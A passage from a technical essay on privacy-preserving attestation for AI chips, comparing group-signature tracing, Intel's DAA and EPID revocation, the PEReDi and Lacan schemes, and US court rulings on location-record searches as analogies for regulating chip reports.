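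Nymble's tickets could also reveal when one chip submits reports for two. A user has only one ticket per period for each site, so the site can detect a ticket that is used twice. If every genuine chip had one ticket per hour for each verifier, a verifier could count the working chips by counting tickets, without being able to link one hour's reports to the next.

### Recent work on revocation and tracing

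Recent designs improve other parts of these systems, but none from 2025 or 2026 appears to offer a better way to limit a trace by date. Tran and colleagues took the tag in their quantum-resistant scheme from a verifier-local revocation scheme and used the revocation token as a tracing key. That key has no start or end date. They doubt that every revocation scheme can be converted this way. They also note that verifier-local revocation works only for groups with a fixed membership, which would be awkward for a chipmaker that adds chips every week.

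A dated trace is also only as reliable as the dates on the reports. The scheme in *Efficient Dynamic Group Signatures with Forward Security* (Mohammadali and AlTawy, 2026) prevents new members from signing for periods before they joined. In a fleet, this would stop someone from enrolling a chip today and giving it a false history of good behaviour. One version also prevents the manager from framing members.

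*k-Anonymous Group Signatures* (Banerjee, Bozhko and Rupp, 2025) presents a method that makes tracing take much less computation when there are many signatures, but it necessarily gives up unlinkability. For chips that report every hour, that loss would outweigh the savings in computation.

The patent *Cryptographic methods and systems for managing digital certificates with linkage values* (2023) describes a way to revoke a car's certificates temporarily, which would give the vehicle system the end date it lacks.

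### Whether a revoked chip's past should stay protected

Investigators can object that protecting a chip's past also protects earlier offences. An operator caught on day 301 may have been breaking the rules since day 1, and the evidence would be in the archive. A trace that starts on day 305 misses that evidence and covers only a period when the operator may already know about the investigation. Nakanishi and Funabiki concede that linking all of a member's signatures is useful against an "illegal person", though they consider it undesirable in most cases.

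The objection is stronger for AI chips than for vandalism on Wikipedia. People who run a website mostly want the vandalism to stop, so blocking future visits is enough. A regulator that suspects a secret training run wants to know what the chips did over the past weeks or months, and the run may have finished before anyone noticed.

Tsang and colleagues make a good counterargument. A complaint in Nymble does not expose a user's past, so a site can block someone on its own judgement, without defining vandalism precisely. They call this *subjective blacklisting*. If complaints did expose the past, sites would have to be careful about when and why they complained, and users would worry about being judged unfairly.

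A regulator could accept weaker evidence for tracing a chip from a chosen date onward than for tracing its full history, because a false alarm would do less harm. The risk is that officials would then start many more traces.

Investigators could also see some of a chip's past reports without a key to all of them, for example by having an opener open old reports one at a time. This works if something narrows the search. If 40 old reports contain the same unapproved software measurement as the suspicious one, opening them exposes at most 40 chips. Without such a lead, almost every report the opener opened would belong to another chip.

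Someone would also have to check that the opener opened only those 40. Naderpour et al. (2017) propose a way to audit de-anonymisation in the vehicle system that works even if the parties involved are dishonest, as long as they do not collude.

Another option is to compare reports without identifying the signers. In the vehicle system, the misbehaviour authority can ask whether two certificates belong to the same car, and a linkage authority can reply with only a yes or no. The same check on the 40 old reports would show which came from the suspect chip and reveal nothing else about the rest. But enough of these checks would add up to a full trace. Brecht and colleagues recommend requiring authorisation for each request, limiting the number of requests and regularly auditing the logs.

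A court could also order a trace of a limited period in the past. Nakanishi and Funabiki's tokens allow this directly, because the manager can release the tokens for days 290 to 300 and no others. With a hash chain, releasing an old seed would expose everything after it. The linkage authorities could instead release the linkage values for a single week, which do not reveal the seed. That would take 180 bytes for 20 certificates.

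The authorities could limit how far back any court could reach by keeping only the seed from 90 days ago, hashing it forward each day and deleting the previous one. Investigators could then trace a chip's last 90 days but nothing earlier, provided the authorities deleted the old issuing records on the same schedule. This would probably suit AI chips better than a trace that starts on the day of discovery, because it would cover many recent training runs. An operator that hid a violation for more than 90 days would start to escape the trace, so lawmakers would have to base the limit on how long such violations usually take to discover.

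## Intel's anonymous attestation: linking at one verifier and excluding an unnamed chip

Outsiders cannot easily check that an authority has deleted its old secrets on time. Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) specification, and Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) avoid this problem because no authority has a secret that could identify a chip. EPID extends DAA, and Intel supported it with an online service until 2025.

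Both schemes work like group signatures without an opener. A verifier can still sometimes link a chip's reports to one another, and EPID can exclude a misbehaving chip without revealing which one it is. Applying either scheme to AI chips is an inference, although Brickell and Li's *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* mentions a graphics chip among the devices that might use EPID.

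### The go-between that DAA replaced

The group that wrote the TPM specification first tried to protect privacy with a go-between called a Privacy CA (certification authority), which Camenisch (2007) describes in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*. The Privacy CA knew each TPM's permanent key. To sign reports, the TPM created a fresh key, which the Privacy CA certified after checking the permanent one. The verifier saw only the fresh key.

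However, the Privacy CA had to take part in every transaction, which made it hard to keep secure. If it shared its records with a verifier, or the records leaked, the verifier could identify the TPM. NVIDIA's attestation service is in a similar position today, since it receives the certificate behind each report.

*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) removed the go-between. The chip gets a certificate once, when it joins the group, and afterwards proves in zero knowledge that it has one. About 200 million TPMs were in circulation when *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability* (Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues) examined the scheme, but few of them may have used it. Intel recalls noticing a lack of services for general-purpose attestation with TPMs when it designed its own system.

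### One tag in every report

Each report contains a tag:

K = B^f

Here f is a secret number that the chip picks when it joins, and B is a number called the *base*. The calculation uses remainders, as in the 2004 traceable signature scheme. The report includes B, K and a proof that the chip has a certificate for the same f. Nobody can feasibly work out f from B and K.

With a *named base*, the chip calculates B by hashing the verifier's name. B is then the same in all the chip's reports to that verifier, and so is K. For a small example, suppose the modulus is 23 and two chips report to two verifiers:

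| | Tag at the regulator (B = 4) | Tag at the cloud customer (B = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with f = 3 | 18 | 12 |
| Chip with f = 6 | 2 | 6 |

The regulator sees the tag 18 in every report from the first chip, so it can link them. If it compares notes with the cloud customer, neither can tell whether 18 belongs with 12 or with 6. (With numbers this small they could find f by trial and error, but with full-size numbers they could not.)

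The verifiers must not be able to choose their bases directly. If the cloud customer could choose 16, the square of the regulator's base, the first chip's tag there would be 16^3, which leaves 2. The square of its tag at the regulator is 324, which also leaves 2. By squaring tags this way, the two verifiers could match all their records. Hashing names prevents this because nobody knows how the resulting bases are related.

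With a *random base*, the chip picks a new B for every report, so K changes too. Nobody without f can link two reports, even at the same verifier.

Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Basenames* gives two examples of why a verifier might want a named base. A shop could build a profile of each anonymous customer without being able to combine it with other shops' profiles. A voting machine could use a different name for each office on the ballot, so that nobody can vote twice for one office or link a voter's choices across offices.

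Like Nymble's tickets, named bases could help a verifier count AI chips. If the regulator in the invented fleet used its own name plus the date as the base, each chip would produce one tag per day for that regulator. The 50,000 chips should produce 50,000 different tags, and if one chip reported in place of a missing one, the regulator would count only 49,999. It could link the six reports a chip sends each day, but not reports from different days. If the base stayed the same all year, it could link about 2,190 reports per chip. Camenisch treats how often to change the base as a policy question for the verifier.

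Such a count is accurate only if the linking is. Bernhard and colleagues found that the security model behind DAA set no requirements for linking. A scheme could satisfy the model even if its linking test matched every pair of reports, or matched none. They also describe an attack on linking in the deployed scheme and say the flaw is easy to fix.

A named base also gives the verifier a log of each chip's reports, without naming the chip, before anyone is under suspicion. If a single report reveals the operator, for example through its location, the verifier can link that chip's whole log to the operator. Intel warns in its documentation that a named base creates a unique pseudonymous identifier, and recommends telling users about it and giving them control over its use.

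### When a chip's secret leaks

If someone extracts f from a chip and publishes it, the manager of the revocation lists adds it to a list of leaked keys. Verifiers then raise the B in each new report to the power f and reject the report if the result is K.

The test works equally well on old reports. Suppose the chip with f = 3 once used the random base 8. Its tag was 8^3 = 512, which leaves a remainder of 6, so anyone who kept the pair (8, 6) can now recognise the report. Publishing f therefore has the same effect as releasing a tracing key, because it exposes the chip's whole history at every verifier that kept B and K.

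The manager of the 2004 traceable signature scheme has every chip's tracing key, but under EPID only the chip knows its secret f, so an authority cannot choose to trace a chip whose hardware is intact. This holds only if the chip picks f itself, as the published protocol requires.

Brickell and Li made old reports traceable, "to penalize the revoked platform". They argue that an issuer cannot abuse this because it doesn't know the key. But like publishing a tracing key, this traceability can also penalize an honest owner whose chip a thief has broken into.

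### Shutting out a chip known only from one report

A thief who extracts an EPID key may keep it secret. Brickell and Li give the example of software that copies protected films. Its author could use a stolen EPID key to get a content key from a server and put only the content key in the software. Investigators who found the software could work out which signature was used to get the content key, but they wouldn't have the EPID key.

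DAA has no good answer to this. With random bases, nobody can recognise the stolen key's next signature. With a named base, one verifier can reject the tag it has seen, but the same tag is no use to other verifiers. Brickell and Li (2007), in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, solved the problem by making every chip prove that it did not make the bad report:

1. The verifier sends the bad report to the revocation manager, along with other evidence against the chip.
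2. The manager checks that a group member signed the report, then adds its B and K to a signed list.
3. When a chip next wants to report, the verifier sends it the current list.
4. For each entry, the chip proves that its own f does not turn that B into that K.

The culprit cannot complete the last step, so it can no longer produce a valid report. Nobody has learned which chip it is.

The simplest way to prove innocence would be for the chip to raise the listed B to the power of its own f and show that the result differs from K. But that result would be the same every time the chip reported, so verifiers could use it to link the chip's reports. The chip therefore picks a fresh random number x for each entry and calculates three values:

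- U = B^x
- V = K^x
- W = U^f

The chip also proves that it used the same x in U and V, and the same f in W as in its own tag. If the chip made the bad report, V and W are equal.

Suppose the list contains the pair (8, 6) and the modulus is 23. An innocent chip with f = 6 picks x = 4 and gets U = 2, V = 8 and W = 18. V and W differ, so the verifier accepts the report. In its next report, the chip picks x = 5 and gets U = 16, V = 2 and W = 4, which look unrelated to the first set. If the culprit, which has f = 3, picked x = 4, it would get W = 8, the same as V.

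#### No openers, and no secret tracing

Brickell and Li considered giving the revocation manager an opener's key, which would have made exclusion much simpler. They decided against it because the manager could then find out who had made any signature without that person knowing. Under EPID, a user who is not on a revocation list can be sure that nobody, including the issuer, is tracing them.

An investigator also learns nothing about a chip's past activity by putting it on the list. A listed pair does not match the chip's earlier reports. Verifiers cannot check old reports against a newer list either, because each report's proofs cover only the list the chip received at the time.

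#### Excluding a chip by name

The 2007 version has another list for chips that the issuer can identify. When a chip joins, it gives the issuer a tag made with the issuer's own base. If an operator later reports the chip stolen, the issuer can put that tag on the list, and the chip can no longer prove it is in good standing. Its earlier reports stay anonymous because they used random bases.

However, the issuer could use the joining tags to identify a chip. If a verifier got the chip to sign with the issuer's base, the tag in its report would match the one in the joining records. A chip that accepts named bases should therefore refuse the issuer's base. Brickell and Li left the issuer's list out of their later version.

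### Honest chips pay for each entry

In the 2007 scheme, each bad report on the list adds about six exponentiations for the chip and six for the verifier. Brickell and Li suggested groups of 10,000 members with at most 2% revoked, so a full list would have 200 entries and require about 1,200 exponentiations from each side per report. The later version requires three per entry from the chip and two from the verifier. If each exponentiation takes a millisecond, 200 entries would take the chip 1.2 seconds under the 2007 scheme and 0.6 seconds under the later one.

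That delay could annoy someone waiting for a web page, but it would hardly matter for an AI chip that reports once an hour. A small security processor might be slower, though, and the list could grow quickly because reports are unlinkable. If a chip made 24 bad reports before anyone noticed, the manager could not tell that they came from the same chip, and might list all 24 when one entry would be enough.

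Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation* notes that each entry slows signing for the whole group. If a chip's key becomes public, the issuer can move the chip to the list of leaked keys, which adds no work for honest chips. If signing becomes too slow, the issuer can revoke the entire group and set up a new one. Smaller groups keep lists short, but every report shows which group the signing chip belongs to. A group of 10,000 chips in the invented fleet would contain the chips of about 40 average operators. If the manufacturer grouped chips by shipment, the group might contain chips from only a few operators.

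Versions that resist quantum computers are much slower. In *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*, Jeudy and Sanders (2026) report that a scheme by Chen and colleagues takes close to 90 seconds to make an 11.8 MB signature with 1,000 entries on the list. An earlier lattice scheme needed hundreds of seconds and about 850 MB.

Jeudy and Sanders's design reduces the size to about 170 kB for 10 entries and 5.3 MB for 1,000, but they have not yet implemented it. At 5.3 MB per report, the hypothetical fleet would produce 2.3 petabytes a year. Verifiers could discard most of that after checking it, as long as they kept the tags they might need to test against leaked keys.

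### What Intel ran, and why it stopped

Intel used EPID in Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that protects a program and its data from the rest of the machine. According to Intel, each processor received its own signing key in a group of a million processors of the same type. A company enrolling to check reports had to choose permanently between random and named bases. Even with a named base, the company could not tell which processor had signed a report. Intel advised that linkable reports might require users' consent.

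Companies sent the reports to Intel's online service for checking, and also had to fetch the revocation list from the service and pass it to the processor. Intel explains that a valid processor would fail the check if it signed against an altered list, or against an empty list when members of its group had been revoked. A failed check therefore did not prove that the processor was on the list.

Intel's data-centre customers moved away from EPID first. Intel's Xeon Scalable server processors have not supported it from the Ice Lake generation onward. Intel says this was mainly because customers preferred a replacement that gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. Intel's *End of Life Announcement* says the company limited access to the development version of the EPID service on 29 September 2024.

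Intel shut down the service on 2 April 2025. Many of the products that used it were no longer supported, and newer ones worked only with its replacement, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). DCAP uses ECDSA, an ordinary signature method in which a verifier checks each signature against the signer's own public key, so reports checked with the same key can be linked. Intel also offered customers a hosted checking service, Trust Authority.

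An Intel introduction to DCAP lists four problems that DCAP was meant to address. Some data centres cannot reach internet services while running, some companies do not want to leave trust decisions to others, and some distributed applications are better off not depending on a single checker. The fourth is that some environments "have requirements that conflict with the privacy properties that EPID provides".

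Three of these problems concern who checks the reports, and only the last concerns anonymity. Intel does not say there what the conflicting requirements were, but a company checking its own servers would obviously want to know which one answered. The same company might want to hide that from a regulator or competitor. The end of Intel's service still sets a discouraging precedent for AI chips, because they run in data centres, where customers gave up anonymous reports most readily. Intel described the EPID service as meant for privacy-focused use on PCs and workstations.

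Ordinary certificates also make it easier to exclude a chip. Researchers behind an attack called TEE.fail built a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine SGX key, and Intel responded by updating its lists of revoked certificates. Verifiers only have to check these lists, and honest chips do no extra work. The attack also casts doubt on Brickell and Li's expectation that revocation would be rare because extracting a key requires a physical attack.

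EPID has outlasted the service. Jeudy and Sanders say it is an international standard used in billions of chips, and they and others are still improving it.

### Verifiers can agree on a shared name

Named bases prevent verifiers from linking their records only if the verifiers use different names. If all four verifiers in the invented fleet asked for reports under the name "AI chip register", each chip would give all four the same tag. They could then combine their records into a log of 8,760 reports per chip per year.

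Intel's documentation says that the verifier and the signer must agree on the name, but leaves the method to system builders. A chip could refuse any name that did not belong to the requesting verifier. That would require a trustworthy list of verifiers' names, and a government could still order several verifiers to share a name.

The operator would at least know if two verifiers used the same name. The chip needs the name to calculate the tag, so the operator can record which names verifiers ask for and complain if two match. An operator has no such warning when a manager secretly uses a tracing key. A new shared name also links only later reports, not those that chips have already signed under separate names or with random bases.

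### Exclusion does not find a smuggled chip

Suppose a report in the invented fleet shows that the chip that signed it is in a country where it should not be. The regulator puts the report on the list, and the smuggled chip can no longer make valid reports. The regulator still does not know which chip it is, who exported it or where it goes next. If the chip's reports were the only clue to its location, excluding it also leaves the regulator with no way to track it.

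The chip can also keep training models after it loses the ability to sign. That loss hurts the owner only if something else depends on valid reports, such as software updates or customers who insist on them. In Brickell and Li's film example, the thief stole the key to obtain films and could no longer do so once it was revoked, but a smuggler who never meant to send reports would lose nothing.

The list can help an investigator find a chip if the investigator can see which device is responding. Brickell and Li imagine driving licences that use EPID. An airport agent would give the licence a list of people wanted by the police, and the licence would prove that its holder is not among them. The licence is anonymous, but the agent can see which traveller fails the check.

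An inspector inside a data centre could do the same by giving each chip a list containing only the suspicious report, much like demanding a denial under Blazy and Pointcheval's scheme. The inspector would first have to know which data centre to visit, but a verifier that recognised operators by their network addresses could run the test remotely. Brickell and Li have the revocation manager sign every list, which prevents a verifier from making its own. Jeudy and Sanders instead want to let each verifier keep its own list, so that it can exclude users without asking a central authority. On AI chips, this would also make it easier to find out who signed a particular report.

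## A digital currency and an anonymous network with separate opening and tracing

EPID gives no authority the power to identify the signer of a bad report or to find the same chip's other reports. Many designers of electronic money have included both powers so that police can find blackmailers and money launderers. *PEReDi* (2022), a central bank currency designed by Kiayias, Kohlweiss and Sarencheh, and the anonymous network *Lacan* both have a separate procedure for each power. Tracing someone requires a separate decision in PEReDi, whereas in Lacan it follows from one proven violation. Neither design concerns AI chips, so applying them to chip reports is an inference.

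### Owner tracing and coin tracing

In the electronic cash of the 1990s, a customer withdrew digital coins from a bank and spent them at a shop, which then deposited them at the bank. The bank signed each coin without seeing its final form, so it could not recognise the coin when the shop deposited it or tell who had spent it.

This anonymity could also help criminals. Camenisch, Maurer and Stadler (1996), in *Digital Payment Systems with Passive Anonymity-Revoking Trustees*, discuss giving trustees the power to lift it in suspicious transactions. Frankel, Tsiounis and Yung, in *Fair Off-Line e-Cash Made Easy* (1998), describe two ways for a trustee to do so:

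- In *owner tracing*, the bank gives the trustee the record of a deposited coin. The trustee returns information that identifies the customer who spent it.
- In *coin tracing*, the bank gives the trustee the record of a withdrawal. The trustee returns a value that the bank can look for among its deposits, which shows where the coin went.

In a blackmail case, investigators need coin tracing to find where the blackmailer spent the money. Owner tracing would only lead back to the victim, who withdrew the ransom.

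Tsiounis and Yung later designed the 2004 traceable signature scheme with Kiayias. Owner tracing corresponds to opening a report. Coin tracing is narrower than tracing a chip, because it starts from one withdrawal and does not cover the customer's other withdrawals. The closest equivalent for a chip would be tracing one week's batch of certificates.

Frankel and colleagues also recall a 1996 proof that coins in any such system cannot be unlinkable to an attacker with unlimited computation if a trustee has either power. The same reasoning suggests that an archive of traceable chip reports always contains enough information to identify the signers, so only the difficulty of the calculation protects them.

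#### When tracing spreads to later owners

Coins change hands, so tracing one can expose people who had nothing to do with a crime. Garman, Green and Miers (2016) designed a digital currency in which authorities can trace either a chosen user or a "tainted" coin, such as a ransom payment. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025), every coin derived from a tainted one also stays traceable, unless an exchange removes the mark.

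*Track me if you can* (2026) proposes marking a coin with an encrypted number that wears off. Each ageing step multiplies the mark by a large number N and keeps only a fixed count of its last digits in base N. With N = 10 and three digits kept, a mark of 4 becomes 40, then 400, then 4,000, which is cut to 000. The tracing authority then decrypts the mark to zero, as it would for a coin that was never marked.

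Chips also change hands. If a suspect chip carried such a mark and each sale aged it, the mark would disappear after a set number of sales, and later buyers would not be traced. The marks in the chip's older reports would still be readable.

### How PEReDi's authorities act together

A central bank digital currency is electronic money that a central bank issues. One example is the digital euro, which the European Central Bank is developing (Senn, Judmayer and colleagues, 2026, *Systematization of Knowledge*). If one institution could read every payment, it could watch everyone who used the currency. PEReDi therefore divides the power to lift privacy among several authorities, which also maintain the ledger of payments.

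To revoke the privacy of one transaction, the authorities proceed as follows:

1. When the payment takes place, the payer and the payee each send the authorities an encrypted record that updates only their own account. Sarencheh, Kiayias and Kohlweiss, in *PARScoin*, note that both people have to take part, so nobody can pay a person who is offline.
2. If the payment later looks suspicious, the authorities take its encrypted records from the ledger as their input.
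3. A quorum of authorities decrypts the records jointly, each using its own share of the key.
4. The result shows the details of that payment and who took part in it.

Tracing starts with a named user, and a quorum of the authorities works together to find that user's transactions on the ledger. The authorities may have learned the name by revoking the privacy of a payment, but that revocation does not start a trace. Kiayias, Kohlweiss and Sarencheh say their tracing method is much faster than earlier ones.

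Revoking the anonymity of one payment exposes two people, and one of them may be innocent. A chip report has only one signer, but some proposed reports list the other chips the signer works with, so opening or tracing these reports could expose those chips too.

#### Decrypting without putting the key together

PEReDi uses threshold ElGamal encryption. The 2004 traceable signature scheme hides a chip's identity with ordinary ElGamal encryption, so its small example can show how a quorum would open a report. In that example, the modulus is 23, the opener's secret is z = 4, and a report with T1 = 13 and T2 = 18 encrypts A = 9.

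Suppose three authorities replace the opener, and any two of them can open a report. Their shares are points on a line that starts at z. If z = 4 and the line is 4 + 3i, authorities 1, 2 and 3 get 7, 10 and 13, and the 13 becomes 2 because exponents repeat every 11 steps in this example. Two points are enough to work out z, but one is not.

1. Authority 1 raises T2 to its share. 18^7 leaves 6.
2. Authority 2 does the same. 18^10 leaves 9.
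3. They combine the results as 6² / 9 = 4, which equals T2^z.
4. They divide T1 by 4, as the single opener did, and get the chip's A, 9.

Neither authority learns z or the other's share, so neither can open the next report alone. The authorities should generate the shares jointly, because a single party that handed them out would know z.

#### How many authorities should have to agree

PEReDi's guarantees hold as long as only a "suitably bounded minority" of the participating entities is corrupt. In PARScoin, a later design by the same three researchers, the system's builders choose the threshold.

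Requiring more authorities to open a chip report makes abuse harder but obstruction easier. If five authorities supervise the reports and any three can open one, three corrupt members can unmask operators in secret, and three who refuse can block an investigation. If four must agree, it takes four corrupt members to abuse the power, but only two to block an investigation. Under a treaty, two allied states could then protect each other's chips.

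The authorities could also hold each chip's tracing key, x, in shares. To test a report, each would raise T5 to its share of x, and they would combine the results and compare the outcome with T4. The key would never leave the committee, unlike one released to clerks, so the trace would end when too few members were willing to continue. Testing all 360 million reports in the invented fleet's archive would take each participating authority about 100 hours on one processor core, at a millisecond per calculation.

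Tracing reveals more than opening, so it could require four of the five authorities while opening required three. But three authorities could get around the higher quorum by opening every report in the archive and picking out the suspect's. The higher quorum would therefore be useful only if someone outside the committee could count the reports it opened.

### How Lacan links a broken rule to a sender

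On an anonymous network, relays pass messages along so that others cannot tell who is communicating with whom. People who abuse websites can hide behind the same relays. Under Lacan, published in September 2026, each website or other receiver announces a *contract*, a test that anyone can run on a message and that always gives the same yes-or-no answer for that message. For example, it might check that the message contains no word from a public blocklist. A sender who objects to the contract can decline to connect.

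Lacan then works in seven steps:

1. The sender picks at least three relays. It signs a value that identifies the new session, along with the time, using a traceable signature.
2. The receiver checks the signature, which does not show who the sender is.
3. During the session, each relay stores a hash of every packet it forwards.
4. If a message breaks the contract, the receiver sends it to the verifier, along with its encrypted form, the session's key and the sender's signature. (In Lacan, the verifier is a trusted party that investigates complaints. The website plays the part of a verifier of chip reports.)
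5. The verifier runs the contract on the message and checks that the encrypted form really decrypts to it.
6. The verifier questions the relays one by one, from the last back to the first. Each must prove its place on the path and say whether it forwarded the packet. More than half must say yes.
7. The verifier opens the signature and checks that it names the sender at the start of the path. If so, it gives the receiver the sender's identity and tracing key together.

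Most of these checks protect senders from false accusations. Without them, a dishonest website could invent an abusive message and claim that a visitor had sent it. If a check fails, the website learns nothing about the sender, and the verifier can determine whether the website or a relay is at fault.

The website uses the tracing key to recognise the sender's later sessions and refuse them. As in the 2004 scheme, the key also works on earlier signatures, so if the website kept them, it can also link the sender's past sessions, including those in which the sender obeyed the contract.

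Lacan limits when a complaint can begin. A website cannot apply a new contract to a session that started under the old one. It may also have to report a violation within a set period, such as 24 hours from the session's start, because the relays then delete their hashes. But a complaint made in time can expose sessions from a year ago. A chip law with a deadline for complaints would have the same gap unless it also limited how far back the trace could reach.

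#### Whom Lacan's users have to trust

Everyone has to trust the verifier. Like the manager in the 2004 scheme, it can unmask anyone even if no one has complained, and a dishonest verifier can ignore the seven steps. Lacan's designers suggest replacing it with several verifiers, more than half of whom would have to agree to open a signature. They outline this version but do not explain how the verifiers would release a tracing key.

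An honest sender stays anonymous only if at most one party among the relays and the receiver is dishonest. Each packet looks the same along the whole path because relays have to recognise it later, so a state that watches both ends can match the sender to the receiver.

Catching a dishonest sender requires more than half of the relays on its path to be honest. This is a serious weakness because the sender picks the relays and can pick ones that will collude with it. *Lacan* lists this as an open problem. It also considers requiring all the relays to confirm a packet, which would better protect innocent senders but let a single corrupt relay protect a guilty one.

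#### What Lacan costs to run

Lacan's designers tested it on an Intel server processor. With three relays, setting up a session took the sender and the receiver about 100 million processor cycles each, mainly because of the traceable signature. At two billion cycles a second, that is 50 milliseconds. Each 512-byte data packet took about 10,000 cycles at each machine, or 5 microseconds, because the signature is needed once per session, not for each packet. With eight processor cores and larger packets, a relay could forward 14.37 gigabits a second.

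The verifier needed about 100 million cycles to check a complaint, plus the time to run the contract and wait for each relay to reply. The hashes take up the most storage space. A relay that forwards 5.4 gigabits a second in small packets needs 3.6 terabytes to store one day's hashes.

AI chips report so rarely that they could sign every report. At 50 milliseconds per signature, a chip that reports every hour would spend about seven minutes a year signing, although a small security processor would take longer. If checking a signature also took 50 milliseconds, each verifier in the invented fleet would need about 63 days of processor time a year, which one core could supply.

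A chip system would also need far fewer checks than Lacan. The chip signs the text of each report, so the signature proves that the chip made that statement. An authority would only have to check the signature, run the published test on the report and open it, without reconstructing a path or querying relays.

### One decision or two

| | PEReDi | Lacan |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts opening | The authorities choose a transaction | A message breaks the contract |
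| Who must agree to it | A quorum of authorities | One verifier |
| What prompts tracing | The authorities choose a user | The same broken contract |
| Who can trace | A quorum of authorities | The receiver, once it has the key |

Each system lacks a protection that the other has. PEReDi's cryptography stops one corrupt authority from acting alone, but it does not require the authorities to have a reason, so a quorum could trace someone who had done nothing wrong. Lacan's procedure requires proof of a violation, but users must trust one verifier to follow it.

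A court could give PEReDi's authorities a reason to act. *Unlinkable divisible electronic cash* calls for trustees to lift anonymity only from the payment record named in a judge's order. But decryption works without an order, so the authorities would have to refuse to take part until they had seen one.

#### When tracing can safely be automatic

With automatic tracing, operators know in advance what will happen if they break a rule, and officials cannot spare a favoured company or pursue an unpopular one. It also avoids the delay of asking a committee twice.

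The rule must leave no room for interpretation. Lacan limits contracts to exact tests because a vague rule would give receivers an excuse to unmask people. "The software measurement is on this list of banned programs" is exact enough, but "the chip appears to be helping with a secret training run" is too vague.

Honest operators must also be very unlikely to break the rule. Suppose one company in the invented fleet installs an urgent security update on its 250 chips on day 301, a day before the regulator adds the update to its approved list. All 250 chips then report an unapproved measurement, which is an exact and provable violation. Under Lacan's approach, the regulator would receive 250 tracing keys, which would link 1.8 million earlier reports. A committee could instead open one report and telephone the company, without opening or tracing any others.

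Stolen keys are another reason for caution, because a thief could break the rule in an innocent owner's name. An exact test cannot detect the theft, but a person reviewing the case might.

Duplicate reports may be the best candidate for automatic tracing, because a chip that works correctly never needs to make two different reports for the same slot. Spending the same coin twice is a similar offence in electronic cash, and some schemes identify the double-spender without a trustee. The scheme in *short ecash* also lets others link all the coins that person has spent, but only after the double-spending.

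A simple equation can reveal the identity of a chip that cheats by reporting twice in the same hour. Suppose a chip's identity is 7 and its secret mask for that hour is 4. When a verifier sends a challenge c, the chip must answer 7c + 4. A challenge of 2 gives the answer 18, which many combinations of identity and mask could produce. If the chip reports again in the same hour and the challenge is 5, the answer is 39. Anyone with both answers can then calculate the chip's identity as (39 − 18) / (5 − 2) = 7. Real schemes use very large numbers and a proof that the chip followed the formula.

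Such a scheme could catch a chip reporting in place of a missing one, and no authority could misuse it against a chip that reported once. But a chip that lost power after sending a report and then answered a new challenge for the same hour would accidentally reveal its identity. To prevent this, the chip would need to store each report before sending it and resend exactly the same report if challenged again for that hour.

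#### When tracing needs its own decision

A separate decision on tracing suits cases in which the first report proves little. A slow network may cause a failed location check, and a faulty update may cause an odd measurement. Investigators can open the report to learn whom to ask, and the operator's answer may end the case. If it does not, they can give the committee that answer when they request a trace. The law would have to settle what they must show at that point, a question American courts already face when police want more of a phone's location history.

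The second decision protects operators only if the committee sometimes refuses. If it approved every trace within minutes of an opening, the result would be much like Lacan's, but without Lacan's requirement to prove a violation. Publishing how many requests the committee received and refused would help outsiders judge whether the second decision protects operators.

A chip system could also make only part of the tracing automatic. After a proven violation, the authority could release tokens that match only the chip's reports to the complaining verifier from that day on. That would be enough for Lacan's main purpose, recognising an offender who comes back. The chip's earlier reports and its reports to other verifiers would stay unlinkable unless a committee decided otherwise. The key should go to a clerk who works for neither side, because the complaining verifier may be a cloud customer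 and the chip's next user may be that customer's competitor.

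## Phone location searches in US courts: length of record and number of bystanders

American courts have argued for decades about how much of a person's past movements police may see, and more recently about how many bystanders they may search to find one suspect. The rulings concern cars and phones, so they apply to chip reports by analogy. The analogy fails in places, mainly because most chip operators are companies.

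The courts were applying the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". A court first asks whether the police carried out a search. If they did not, the amendment does not limit them. If they did, they generally needed a warrant, which a judge or magistrate may issue only if the police show probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. The warrant must specify what the police may search.

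### When a long record reveals more than its parts

In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled that police did not conduct a search when they used a radio beeper, hidden in a container of chloroform, to help them follow a car on one journey along public roads. The justices left open whether the same rule would apply if police could watch any citizen around the clock.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), FBI agents attached a GPS tracker to Jones's vehicle and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Court ruled that this was a search because the agents had trespassed on the vehicle. But five justices, in two concurring opinions, thought that long monitoring would intrude on privacy even without a trespass.

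Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that police could always follow a suspect for a short time, but following someone for weeks was so expensive that they rarely did it. People could therefore reasonably expect that nobody was cataloguing their every movement. Alito said four weeks of tracking was too long, but he did not say where the limit was. Justice Sonia Sotomayor worried about short monitoring as well, because a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can reveal something private.

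Lawyers call the argument against long monitoring the *mosaic theory*. Facts that reveal little separately may reveal a lot together. One visit to a hospital could have many explanations, but a visit every Tuesday for three months probably means treatment.

The mosaic theory also applies to chip reports, which can reveal more together than separately. A competitor could learn almost nothing from one hourly report showing that a chip was busy at 3 am. But if 1,440 linked reports showed that the chip ran at full load for 60 days and stopped a week before its operator released a new model, the competitor could estimate how long the model took to train. The archive holds all 1,440 reports whether or not anyone links them, so the mosaic theory is mainly an argument against linking reports rather than collecting them.

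The tracking in *Jones* resembles tracing a chip from a chosen date onward, because the agents picked their target first and recorded only what happened afterwards.

### 127 days of one man's phone

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered records that already existed when the investigation began. Phone companies log which antennas a phone connects to, and at the time they kept these logs for up to five years. Prosecutors investigating a series of shop robberies obtained the logs for Timothy Carpenter's phone. The logs contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, about 101 a day, and placed the phone near four of the robberies. Each point showed only that the phone was somewhere in a wedge-shaped area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles.

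The prosecutors had used a court order that required only reasonable grounds to believe the logs were relevant to their investigation. The Court ruled five to four that obtaining the logs was a search and that police generally need a warrant for them. John Roberts wrote for the majority that the government could now "travel back in time to retrace a person's whereabouts". The phone companies also logged everyone's movements, so police did not have to choose a suspect in advance.

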